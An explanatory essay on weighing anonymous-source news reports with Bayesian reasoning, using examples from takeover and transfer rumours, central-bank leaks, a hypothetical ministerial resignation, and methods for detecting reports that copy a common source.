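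In football, too, rumours about famous clubs are less likely to be true. In the Spanish newspaper Marca, 3 of 14 rumours about the country's three biggest clubs came true, compared with 11 of 14 about other clubs. The BBC found that Everton, Arsenal and Chelsea were among the most discussed English clubs and had some of the least accurate rumours.

Leaks about new products seem to be more reliable than rumours about takeovers or transfers. AppleTrack's *Apple November 10 event leaderboard update* (2020) scored people and firms that predict Apple's launches at between 54% and 89% accuracy. One likely reason is that a company has already designed a product by the time it leaks, whereas a takeover or transfer still depends on several parties agreeing.

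Leaks from central banks have a less encouraging record. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023), in *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, studied 368 leaks from unnamed insiders at the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks between 2002 and 2021. The leaks moved market interest rates more than policymakers' public statements did. The public statements tended to bring those rates closer to what the bank eventually decided, but the leaks usually did not. The researchers think many of the leaks reflected minority views. Such a leak can accurately describe a disagreement within the bank and still mislead readers about the eventual decision.

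Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for political appointments. In *Ramaphosa's cabinet reshuffle* (2023), a columnist for South Africa's Mail & Guardian doubts that sources "close to the president" are much help, because only the president knows the decision and he may change it at the last moment.

### Why a story that is usually wrong can be strong evidence

A base rate of 33% means that a typical merger rumour has about one chance in three of coming true. To find out how much the rumour itself contributed, a reader also needs to know how likely a bid was without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3% of such companies would receive a bid within a year anyway. Their odds before the rumour are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Afterwards they are 1 to 2, or 0.5. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

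likelihood ratio = odds after the report / odds before the report = 0.5 / 0.031 ≈ 16

Imagine 10,000 companies of this kind, of which 300 will receive a bid and 9,700 won't. Newspapers print rumours about 16% of the first group (48 companies) and 1% of the second (97 companies). A company that will receive a bid is therefore 16 times as likely to be the subject of a rumour. But only 48 of the 145 rumours come true, because so many more companies never receive a bid.

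By this measure, the merger rumour is stronger evidence than the hypothetical resignation report, which had a likelihood ratio of only 4. The resignation report was still right half the time because the prior probability of a resignation was 20%, higher than that of a merger.

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the assumed base rate of 3%. With 10% it would be 4.5, and with 1% almost 50. A stricter test of accuracy can produce a higher ratio. Only 8.4% of the stories named the right bidder and came true within a month, but the chance of that particular bidder making an offer in that month would have been tiny. If it was 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is about 92.

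Reports can also be right often but add little to what readers already expect. The rumours that Pound and Zeckhauser studied were right 43% of the time, but the companies' shares had already risen about 7% more than expected in the month before the column appeared, and they showed no consistent rise or fall on the day itself. Investors who had been paying attention apparently learned little from the column. Similarly, a report that parliament will pass the annual budget will nearly always be right, but readers would have expected it anyway.

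For a typical rumour, a model can use the 33% directly. It should not raise that figure because a newspaper published the rumour, since the 33% already takes publication into account. The likelihood ratio is more useful when the company is unusual. If its founding family has always refused to sell, the chance of a bid might be 0.5% before the rumour. A ratio of 16 would raise that to about 7%, well short of 33%. This assumes that newspapers are as good at filtering rumours about this company as about others.

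Priors also need base rates. A London School of Economics blog post puts the average for British governments between 1945 and 2007 at one to two ministerial resignations per four-year term. In a cabinet of about 20, that gives any one minister less than a 0.2% chance of resigning in a given month. Even a report with a likelihood ratio of 16 would leave the probability at around 3% or below. The 20% prior in the resignation example makes sense only because the minister was already in trouble. *Individual and Collective Performance and the Tenure of British Ministers 1945-1997* (2007) supports that kind of adjustment, finding that ministers facing a second call for their resignation were at significantly higher risk of losing their jobs than those facing a first.

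### Whose record counts when the source has no name

Although readers can't look up the track record of the official in the resignation story, they can look up those of the reporter, the outlet and the type of story. In the merger study, the reporter's identity predicted accuracy better than the newspaper's, and the newspaper's age and circulation didn't predict accuracy at all.

Short track records are easy to misread. After one Apple event in November 2020, AppleTrack's score for the bank Barclays rose from 57.9% to 64.7%, while its score for the trade newspaper DigiTimes rose from 65% to 65.1%. Barclays had presumably made far fewer predictions, so each new one changed its score more.

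A standard remedy is to pull every record towards the average, and to pull short records hardest. Reporters in the merger study were right 37.6% of the time on average. (This differs from the 33.3% for stories, partly because a story by three reporters counts three times.) One way to apply the correction is to pretend that each reporter had already written ten additional stories with exactly average results:

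corrected rate = (correct stories + 10 × 0.376) / (all stories + 10)

Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal was right on 15 of 24 stories, or 62.5%. The correction adds ten hypothetical stories at the average accuracy of 37.6%, which lowers his rate to (15 + 3.76) / 34, or 55%. Andrew Ross Sorkin of the New York Times was right on 8 of 19, or 42%. His corrected rate is (8 + 3.76) / 29, or 41%, which is a small change because he was already near the average. A reporter with no record starts at 37.6%.

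Choosing ten is a judgement about how much reporters really differ. The number should be smaller if they differ a lot, because even a short record is then informative, and larger if they are all about equally good, because most of the variation in their records is then luck.

| Record | Uncorrected | Corrected with 10 average stories | Corrected with 50 average stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 24 | 62.5% | 55% | 46% |
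| 8 of 19 | 42% | 41% | 39% |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 30% | 35% |

There is a case for the larger number, because the records of the 12 most prolific reporters in the study vary about as much as they would by chance if all 12 were equally accurate. Ahern and Sosyura report that Berman's stories were more likely to be right, with about six times the odds of other reporters' stories after allowing for the size and industry of the companies. But the same calculation gives a reporter who was right on 3 of 13 stories odds more than two million times lower than normal. No real difference in skill could be that large, so the method is unreliable for such short records.

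The same correction works for outlets, starting from the 33.3% average for stories. Bloomberg was right on 8 of its 10 original rumours, and the correction lowers its rate from 80% to 57%. The Wall Street Journal's rate of 38.6% barely changes because it is based on 158 rumours.

The formula treats each story as a separate test, so repeated stories need to be removed first. In one summer, the BBC's column linked the striker Romelu Lukaku 14 times with a move to Chelsea that didn't happen. Counting this as 14 mistakes instead of one would make the outlets involved look much worse.

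### Where track records fail

Public records show whether reported takeovers and transfers happened, but many political claims are never confirmed or refuted. The New York Times and the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies disbelieved Donald Trump's claims about Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Senior officials called the reports false. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Recent leaks reinforce why journalist source confidentiality needs protecting* describes how a memo released after a freedom-of-information request supported the newspapers' reporting. Without that request, nobody outside the government could have scored the story as right or wrong.

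Leaving out unresolved claims can distort a track record. Bleacher Report's *Football Writers Week Duncan Castles on Transfer Window Reporting* quotes accuracy rates for British newspapers that range from 13.7% to 35.6%, but these rates cover only rumours about players who later moved or signed a new contract. In politics, a reporter who specialises in what ministers privately think may have no recorded errors because no event could contradict the stories. Resolved stories are limited as training data for language models because they also leave out such claims.

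A leak about a plan can also be accurate even if the plan is later dropped. A news article reprinted in a U.S. House of Representatives document (2019) says the first Trump administration apparently dropped plans to revive secret "black site" prisons after the New York Times revealed them and members of Congress and the cabinet objected. Anyone scoring the story by whether the prisons reopened would mark it wrong, although the plans were real and the story may have helped to stop them. NPR's report that the White House was looking to replace Pete Hegseth is hard to score for the same reason.

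When a story reports a plan or talks, it helps to score whether they existed separately from whether the event took place. A user who asks a chatbot if a minister will resign needs to know how often ministers resign after such reports, with abandoned plans counted as misses. How often the reported plans or talks existed is a fairer measure of a reporter's honesty and care, but it is much harder to find out.

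Track records may not carry over between subjects either. Reuters has strict rules on unnamed sources, yet only 5 of its 26 original merger rumours led to a bid. The sample is small, and some of those stories may have described real talks, but the result is a reason not to infer an outlet's accuracy on takeovers from its general reputation. The advantage of industry specialists also supports this, though the evidence for it is fairly weak. Rates also change over time. Nine of the 37 new merger rumours the researchers found from 2003 came true, compared with 18 of the 37 from 2005.

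Even a long record on the right subject is the reporter's rather than the source's, and the next story may come from a new source. Berman's 15 correct stories could have come mostly from one well-placed banker, and a reader of the 25th story couldn't tell whether that banker was involved. A source may also have built up a good record in order to exploit it later.

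## Discounting a claim for the source's motive

An official whose faction wants the minister gone has a reason to say the minister has resigned, whether or not that is true. The more likely the official would be to tell this story if it were false, the more a reader should discount it.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how much a source's motive can matter. Somebody draws one number from an urn containing a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. A witness with no favourite number could tell 999 different lies, and so would hardly ever name 79 falsely. The probability that 79 was drawn is then 90%, the same as the witness's honesty. If the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5%.

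The witness lies no more often than before but tells this particular lie 111 times as often, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 9,000 to 81, which is too little to overcome prior odds of 1 to 999. Laplace noticed that the bet also makes the witness more likely to report 79 when it does come out. But that probability can rise only from 90% to 100%, which raises the final answer to only 10/121, or 8.3%.

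The official's motive likewise makes both a true leak and an invented one more likely. If it doubled both probabilities, a reader could ignore the motive.

### Is it a fallacy to bring up motives?

Logic textbooks often list attacks on a speaker's motives as a fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, because a claim can be true no matter who makes it. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, replies that people who point out a bias are usually urging caution and don't think they have disproved anything. In one of his examples, a 2005 talk, the Canadian climate scientist Howard Barker showed a slide saying that people with much to lose from policy changes were behind almost all criticisms of global climate predictions. When Hitchcock suggested that this was a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, Barker said that was exactly his point. Hitchcock agrees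 with the textbooks that treating bias as proof that a claim is false would be a mistake.

The textbooks' objection applies better to arguments than to testimony. A reader can check an argument's steps without knowing who wrote it, but the unnamed official offers only their word. If the official hands over the minister's resignation letter, the reporter can examine the letter, and the official's motive matters much less.

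Bayes' rule also supports Hitchcock's distinction between suspicion and disproof. If a source would make the claim whether or not it was true, the reader's estimate should stay at the prior of 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false, and a motive alone rarely makes that the case.

Some personal attacks are irrelevant. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, warns that unconscious biases can make these attacks seem effective even to people who know they are irrelevant. An official's messy divorce is no reason to doubt the resignation story unless it makes a false claim about the minister more likely.

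### A model of the vigilant listener

Motivational vigilance is psychologists' term for adjusting trust in a statement to account for the speaker's intentions and incentives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal listener would do this. A longer account, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, sets out the model in three equations and tests it on people. It deals with advice, such as a friend recommending a credit card.

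The first equation describes what the speaker wants:

R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as signing up for the card. R_L(a) is the listener's reward from that action, and R_S(a) is the speaker's, for instance a referral bonus. The weight λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, which ranges from 0 for a speaker who cares only about their own reward to 1 for a speaker who cares only about the listener's. R_joint(a) is the resulting value of the action to the speaker.

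The second equation gives the probability that the speaker chooses a particular utterance, *u*:

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) ∝ exp[β_S × Σ R_joint(a) × π_L0(a | u)]

A is the set of available actions, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them. L0 is a naive listener who takes advice at face value, and π_L0(a | u) is the probability that this listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*. The sum is the reward the speaker can expect from saying *u*. β_S (beta) measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding thing to say. At 0 the speaker chooses at random, and at high values the speaker almost always picks the best option. "Exp" is the exponential function, which turns the rewards into positive numbers. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total for all possible utterances gives probabilities.

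In the third equation the real listener, L1, reasons backwards from the advice:

P_L1(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The left side is what the listener should believe about their own reward after hearing *u*. The first term on the right comes from the second equation, and the other three are the listener's priors about the speaker's reward, their own reward and the speaker's benevolence. The equation applies Bayes' rule again, with the listener working out how likely this speaker would have been to give this advice in each possible situation. If the listener is unsure how benevolent the speaker is, they add up the results for each possible level of benevolence.

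Suppose there are two credit cards and the listener has no idea which is better. The better card is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. The speaker recommends the first card, for which there may be a bonus worth 1 to the speaker. If naive listeners always follow advice and β_S is 2, the listener should give these probabilities that the first card is better:

| Speaker's benevolence (λ) | No bonus | Bonus |
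|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 64% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |

The bonus makes the half-benevolent speaker less convincing but doesn't affect a fully benevolent one, who would ignore it. A fully selfish speaker is no help with or without the bonus, since without it they don't care which card they recommend.

### How people judged the advice

The first experiment had 626 American participants, who each considered one of three decisions: choosing a credit card, buying a house or taking a medicine. In the credit card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who stood to earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the recommended card was much better for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each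 bonus was, and the researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model.

Trust fell as the bonus grew, but it fell less when participants thought the adviser cared about them. The model's predictions for the 16 combinations correlated with the average ratings at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for medicines, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers had adjusted three of the model's parameters to fit the data. The correlation for individual participants was lower, averaging .60.

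A much cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence, fitted the ratings slightly better overall. The two approaches give different results when the speaker and the listener both gain. To test such cases, the researchers ran a second experiment with 555 people, in which the adviser split the referral bonus equally with the listener. In the medical version, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

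Larger incentives now raised trust. The model's correlation with the average ratings was .96 for all three decisions, while the crude rule's correlations were all negative, from −.21 to −.59, so people don't just mark down anyone with something to gain. But the researchers had explained the shared rewards beforehand and excluded 83 people who didn't understand them, so it is less clear how often people would notice such an arrangement unprompted. The experiments also compared people only with the model, with no real card or house to show whether either was right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, have since asked how language models handle motives.

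### When the reader doesn't know who is speaking

Readers of the resignation story can't rate the official's benevolence because they don't know who the official is, but they can consider who it might be. Suppose the newspaper's "government official" is either an ally of the minister's rival or a civil servant with no stake in the matter.

The rival's ally is eager to talk, and would tell the newspaper about a resignation with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The civil servant is more discreet and has little reason to invent anything, so the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.02. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be the paper's contact should average each column:

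- if the minister is resigning: (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45
- if the minister is staying: (0.4 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.21

The likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.21, or about 2.1, which raises the probability of a resignation from 20% to 35%.

| Who is speaking | Says it if true | Says it if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's ally | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Civil servant | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
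| Either, equally likely | 0.45 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 35% |
| Minister's loyal aide | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 83% |

The ally talks far more readily than the civil servant, so the fact that somebody talked raises the probability that the speaker is the ally from 50% to 85%. It would therefore be a mistake to give the final probabilities for the two equal weight, which would produce an average of 53%. Anonymity is a disadvantage here because a reader who knew that the source was the civil servant could be fairly confident in the claim, while one who doesn't know has to allow for the ally.

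These numbers are invented, and the result is most sensitive to the probabilities of passing on a false story. If that probability is 0.05 for the civil servant instead of 0.02, perhaps because gossip is common in ministries, the probability of a resignation falls from 79% to 60%. However, an editor who catches half of the ally's false stories and lets all the true ones through doubles the ally's likelihood ratio to 3, which raises the probability from 27% to 43%. The ratio of 4 in the original resignation example would suit a reader who thinks there is about an 18% chance that the contact is the ally.

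### Statements against interest

The last row of the table is for a source who speaks against their own interest. An aide who is loyal to the minister would seldom leak a true resignation, but would have even less reason to make one up. This aide is the least likely of the three sources to tell the newspaper about a real resignation, but their report is the most convincing. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which raises the probability of a resignation to 83%.

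This depends on knowing the aide's interest. An aide might invent a resignation to frighten wavering colleagues into backing the minister, or might have recently fallen out with the minister. If such motives raised the probability of a false leak from 0.01 to 0.05, the ratio would fall to 4 and the reader would return to 50%. A source can also negotiate a misleading label. For example, a rival might ask to be described as "an ally of the minister".

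*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who is either honest or biased towards one option, and a listener who doesn't know which. If the adviser will never need the listener's trust again, a biased adviser always recommends the favoured option, so only an honest one would recommend against it. But an adviser who expects to give more advice later wants to seem unbiased. Morris imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. Saying so would make a policy maker more likely to suspect the social scientist of racism and less willing to listen next time, so the social scientist may recommend the policy anyway. If honest advisers care enough about their reputations, the listener learns nothing from their advice.

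A political source may also concede something false to look fair-minded, especially on a matter they don't care much about. A statement against interest is more convincing when the source loses something important to them by making it.

### How differing interests blur a message

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk from a well-informed sender to a receiver who wants something slightly different. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that there are fewer ranges the more the two parties' interests differ.

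*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives a formula for a simple version of this problem. Suppose an official knows the true chance that the minister will leave office, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and always wants readers to think it is ten points higher. If readers believed exact figures, the official would add ten points. Readers would learn to subtract ten, the official would add more, and exact figures would become useless.

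The official can still send two vague messages credibly. The official says "the minister is fairly safe" when the chance is below 30%, and "the minister is in trouble" when it is above. Readers assume the middle of the range, so they estimate 15% after the first message and 65% after the second. At the 30% boundary the official would like them to believe 40%, and both estimates are 25 points away from that, so the official gains nothing by moving the boundary. Three messages could be credible if the official wanted to exaggerate by only five points, but readers would learn nothing if the official wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more.

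A vague leak may come from somebody who knows a great deal. Precise details from a biased source don't help much if nobody can check them. A detail such as "the minister will resign on Thursday" is more useful, because by Friday the reporter will know whether to trust the source again.

That possibility is one reason conversations with reporters are rarely pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and, at the other, situations where people can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they say. A source facing a good editor is somewhere in between. People may also dislike lying for its own sake. In an experiment on biased advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that most participants showed a limited aversion to lying. They also conclude that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication,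 though it doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. This supports the Associated Press practice of telling readers a source's motive when it is relevant.

### Credibility built up to be spent

A source who wants to plant one important lie has a reason to tell the truth until then. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a listener who doesn't know whether a source is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can become credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, then use that credibility to deceive the listener when the stakes are high enough.

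This limits what a track record can show. Suppose one in ten of a reporter's well-informed sources is building trust in order to tell a big lie later. Twenty accurate tips about junior appointments are good evidence that a source is well informed, but they don't lower the one-in-ten chance that a well-informed source plans to lie, because the sources who plan to lie supply accurate tips too. A source gives better evidence of honesty by passing up a chance to gain a lot from lying. A source who is about to leave politics also deserves more caution, because they have less reason to protect their credibility.

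A single lie may not expose the source. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders whose information is sometimes wrong. Since honest insiders also make mistakes, the public can't be sure that a false announcement was a lie, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. A political source who falsely predicts a minister's resignation has a similar excuse, because the minister might have changed course.

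### When a rumour-monger gains by telling the truth

In the stock market, people who spread rumours nearly always have money at stake, yet a fair share of takeover rumours come true. Schmidt explains this by how long the rumour-monger plans to hold the shares. An investor who knows that a company is worth more than its share price, but has to sell soon, needs other people to find out quickly and so benefits from spreading the news. The truth works best because the next information to arrive will confirm it and push the price further.

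An investor who can wait could instead start a false takeover rumour, sell while the price is high, and buy the shares back after the truth comes out and the price falls. Other investors can't tell who started a rumour, but they can still believe it if they think most of the people likely to have started it are short-term investors.

This would explain why takeover rumours came true more often at companies whose institutional owners traded frequently. The account comes from Schmidt's *Stock Market Rumors and Credibility* (2020), which calls its evidence only "suggestive". Trading frequency is also an indirect sign of what an unknown rumour-monger wanted.

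The short-term investor is like the adviser who splits a referral bonus, since both gain more when the listener also gains. In politics, it helps to ask whether a source would still benefit once everyone knew the claim was false. A faction that only wants to embarrass the minister gets a week of bad headlines even if the claim is false, but an official who is quietly recruiting staff for the minister's successor will look foolish if the minister stays.

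### True statements that give a false picture

A source can mislead readers without saying anything false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues call this selective truth-telling. In their example, a researcher funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

Suppose the minister has ten cabinet colleagues. Eight of them want the minister out if the minister is about to resign, and three do if not. The official truthfully tells the newspaper that three named colleagues want the minister out. If a reporter had picked three colleagues at random and found all three hostile, this would be strong evidence of a coming resignation. The probability of that result is 0.467 if eight are hostile and 0.0083 if three are, a likelihood ratio of 56, which would raise the probability of a resignation from 20% to 93%. But the official looked for hostile colleagues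 and could have found three in either case, so the reader should stay at 20%.

The leak may even be evidence against a resignation. An official who wanted to damage the minister, and knew of eight hostile colleagues, would surely have mentioned more than three. Hahn and her co-workers study a familiar version of this inference, damning with faint praise, in which a mildly positive remark makes people think worse of someone. If a referee praises a job applicant only for being punctual and polite, an employer may suspect the referee had nothing better to say.

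*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) used a game called the Stick Contest to test when weak evidence backfires. Its model predicts that this happens only when listeners expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them and to show the strongest evidence available, and the model explained the players' judgements better than the alternatives did. The official's three names should therefore lower a reader's estimate only if the official wants the minister out and knows what the other seven colleagues think. A civil servant who had merely overheard three conversations would name only three colleagues because he had no stronger evidence to give.

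Checking each statement doesn't catch this kind of deception, because each one is true. Strict newsrooms may encourage it, since a source who can't get a lie past the editor can still choose what to leave out. A reporter has to ask how many colleagues the official spoke to and what the others said, and then ring some of them. If the published story mentions only the three hostile colleagues, readers can't tell whether the reporter made these checks.

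## Combining several reports that may share a source

By the evening, two more outlets are reporting that the minister will resign, each citing an unnamed official. Three reports should be more convincing than one, but how much more depends on whether the outlets spoke to three officials or to the same one. Readers usually can't tell which from the attribution lines.

### One official or three

Suppose, as before, that each outlet would report a resignation with probability 0.8 if the minister were resigning and 0.2 if not. The reports are independent if, whether or not the minister is resigning, one outlet's publishing doesn't change the probability that the others will. The probabilities then multiply, so all three outlets would report a true resignation with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and a false one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The likelihood ratio is 64, which raises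 the probability of a resignation from 20% to 94%.

Now suppose the reports have a common source, and the two later outlets repeat whatever the first one publishes. Whenever the first report appears, the other two follow, so the ratio stays at 4 and the reader's estimate stays at 50%.

A reader who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should average the chances of seeing three reports:

- if the minister is resigning: 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656
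- if the minister is staying: 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104

The likelihood ratio is about 6.3, and the probability of a resignation is 61%. This is well below 72%, the midpoint between 50% and 94%, because seeing all three outlets report the resignation also raises the probability of a common source from 50% to 75%. In this example, outlets that copy each other always report the same story, but independent outlets often miss a story that one of them has.

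| Chance of a common source | Likelihood ratio | Probability of resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 94% |
| 1% | 52 | 93% |
| 10% | 20 | 83% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 61% |
| 100% | 4 | 50% |

More outlets don't necessarily strengthen the evidence. If ten outlets all reported the resignation, and the initial chance of a common source was again 50%, the ratio would fall to about 4.5. Ten independent outlets that each miss one true story in five would rarely all report the same one, so these ten almost certainly shared a source.

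Reports can also be partly dependent. Three reporters might each ring the same official, which makes it unlikely that they all misheard but does nothing to rule out that the official lied. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for such cases, in which *k* reports whose errors have correlation ρ (rho) are worth this many independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than two. The formula assumes numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no questions. Still, it shows why the usual remedy of keeping one report per source wastes some evidence. When engineers combine sensor readings and don't know how correlated the errors are, they use cautious rules under which adding an exact copy of a reading changes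 nothing. These rules lose some information when the errors are independent.

### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, a claim comes back to somebody who helped spread it and looks like confirmation. Suppose a broadcaster follows up the newspaper's story by asking a party adviser, who has read the story and says the minister is expected to go. The newspaper then writes that the broadcaster has confirmed its report, but the adviser was only repeating what the first official told the newspaper. This can happen when everybody involved is honest, but an official can also do it on purpose by leaking a story and then citing it.

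False stories can spread widely through repetition. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

AI systems can create the same problem for themselves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents sharing a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply much less independent information than three separate sources would. If a chatbot sends three agents to check the resignation story and all of them retrieve the newspaper's article, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the article itself.

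### Signs of a common source

The easiest check is to follow the citations, as Ahern and Sosyura did when they traced 2,142 articles back to 501 merger rumours. If the broadcaster credits the newspaper and adds nothing, its report shouldn't count separately. If it says its own official confirmed the story, a reader has to ask how that official knows.

An unusual attribution line can help show that reports share a source. Two outlets that both cite "a person who attended Tuesday's dinner" may well have the same contact, whereas "a senior official" could be any of many people. Different descriptions don't prove that the sources are different people, because an official can negotiate one label with a newspaper and another with a broadcaster.

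Timing is harder to interpret. When one report follows another within ten minutes, the second reporter has had little time for fresh reporting. But if the minister told twenty staff at noon, several of them might call different reporters at once, and those reports would be closer to independent. A reporter who publishes a day later has had time to either check the story or copy it.

Shared details are better evidence of a common source, and shared mistakes are the best evidence. All three outlets may correctly name the minister's department because everyone knows it. If all three also give the same wrong date for the minister's appointment, they probably got it from the same place. But that could be an out-of-date official biography, and then the mistake is no evidence of who told them about the resignation.

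Software can look for copied wording, but this is easy to evade. Metales and colleagues found that a detector based on text similarity never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten. They also tried checking whether each report added new names or quotations, which recognised most rewrites by phi4, a small language model. With this check, the share of reworded false claims that a model acting as judge accepted fell from 67% to between 14% and 41%, depending on which copies the check missed. However, the check recognised only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source as another, and invented details can weaken it. When misses are independent, overlooking one copy in ten is enough to make a single source look like two. Missed copies matter because some models count repeated reports as extra support even when given a note that the reports share a source.

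### Estimating accuracy and copying together

Researchers in truth discovery, the study of how to find correct values in conflicting databases, have turned the clue of shared mistakes into a calculation. In the method of Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a program starts with some prior odds that one of two sources copies from the other, then multiplies those odds for every item that both cover:

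- by 1 + c × ε / (1 − ε) if they give the same correct value
- by 1 + c × (n / ε − 1) if they give the same wrong value
- by 1 − c if they give different values

Here ε is the error rate of an independent source, *n* is the number of possible wrong values, and *c* is the fraction of a copier's values that are copied. If ε is 0.2, *n* is 100 and *c* is 0.8, a shared correct value multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared mistake multiplies them by about 400. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of copying would raise that to 61% after ten shared correct values, or to 99% after one shared mistake.

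The factor of 400 assumes there are many ways to be wrong. "Will the minister resign?" has only one wrong answer, so *n* is 1 and a shared mistake multiplies the odds of a common source by just 4.2. A model looking for a common source should therefore compare names, dates and figures rather than the headline claim.

The method also requires knowing which values are wrong, and that depends on which sources copied. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five people, the second about three, and the third about two. The fourth and fifth copy from the third, and the fifth adds some errors. A majority vote gets three of the five people wrong because it in effect counts the third source three times.

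Their program, AccuCopy, begins by treating all sources as equally accurate. It estimates who copies from whom, uses this to estimate which values are correct, re-estimates each source's accuracy from those values, and repeats until the accuracies settle. It has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise the most copied source's values get the most votes early on, its mistakes look correct, and the evidence of copying disappears.

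Copiers still get a small vote, because they may have checked some values themselves. If the program were certain about the copying in this example and *c* were 0.8, the fourth source would count as 0.2 of a vote and the fifth as 0.04. The program would also give accurate sources more weight, using this formula for a source with accuracy *A*:

weight = n × A / (1 − A)

The first three sources each name a different employer for one of the scientists. If their accuracies are 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and there are five possible wrong answers, their weights are about 162, 7.5 and 3.3. This makes the first source's answer about 90% likely to be correct.

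Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, tested the program on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about the authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Allowing for accuracy only | 79% |
| Allowing for copying only | 83% |
| Allowing for both | 87% |
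| Allowing for both, and for similar spellings | 89% |

Accounting for copying helped more than accounting for accuracy. Being copied often was also a poor sign of quality. When the researchers took a majority vote among only the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most, 58% of the author lists were right. A model shouldn't treat an outlet as the most accurate just because it is the most cited.

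The program has trouble telling copying from agreement. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found that the program produced more false alarms on stock market data, where honest sources often give nearly identical numbers. On a second data set without numerical values, it clearly improved the results where 40% to 70% of sources backed the most popular answer. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes.

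Contested news is harder still. A bookshop lists hundreds of books that anyone can check, but three short reports that a minister will resign may share only a handful of details, and nobody knows yet whether they are right. A model could learn from thousands of older stories which outlets usually follow which, and use that to set its prior probability that the reports share a source. This would miss the shared source when two independent newsrooms happened to ring the same official.

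### A source that may be answering at random

AccuCopy estimates which sources are accurate from the claims themselves. A reader can similarly judge an unfamiliar source by whether its claims are plausible. Philosophers have studied this using a model from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002).

In the model, a source is either fully reliable and always right, or unreliable and answers without regard to the truth. An unreliable source asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true. Real sources don't toss coins, but this is a fair way to represent someone whose statements tell us nothing. If the reader gives the claim a prior of *h* and thinks the source is reliable with probability *r*, then after the source asserts the claim:

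probability that the source is reliable = h × r / [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

Suppose *r* and *a* are both 50% and a reader gives the resignation a prior of 20%. Out of 100 such cases, 50 involve a reliable source, which reports a resignation in the 10 cases where there is one. The other 50 involve an unreliable source, which reports a resignation 25 times. Only 10 of the 35 reports come from a reliable source, so the reader's trust in the source falls from 50% to 29%. The reader's belief in the resignation still rises from 20% to 43%, because 15 of the 35 reports are true.

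A second reader, who already thought the minister was finished and gave the claim a prior of 80%, raises the claim's probability to 92% and their estimate of the newspaper's reliability to 62%. This reader now trusts the newspaper more, while the first reader trusts it less after the same report.

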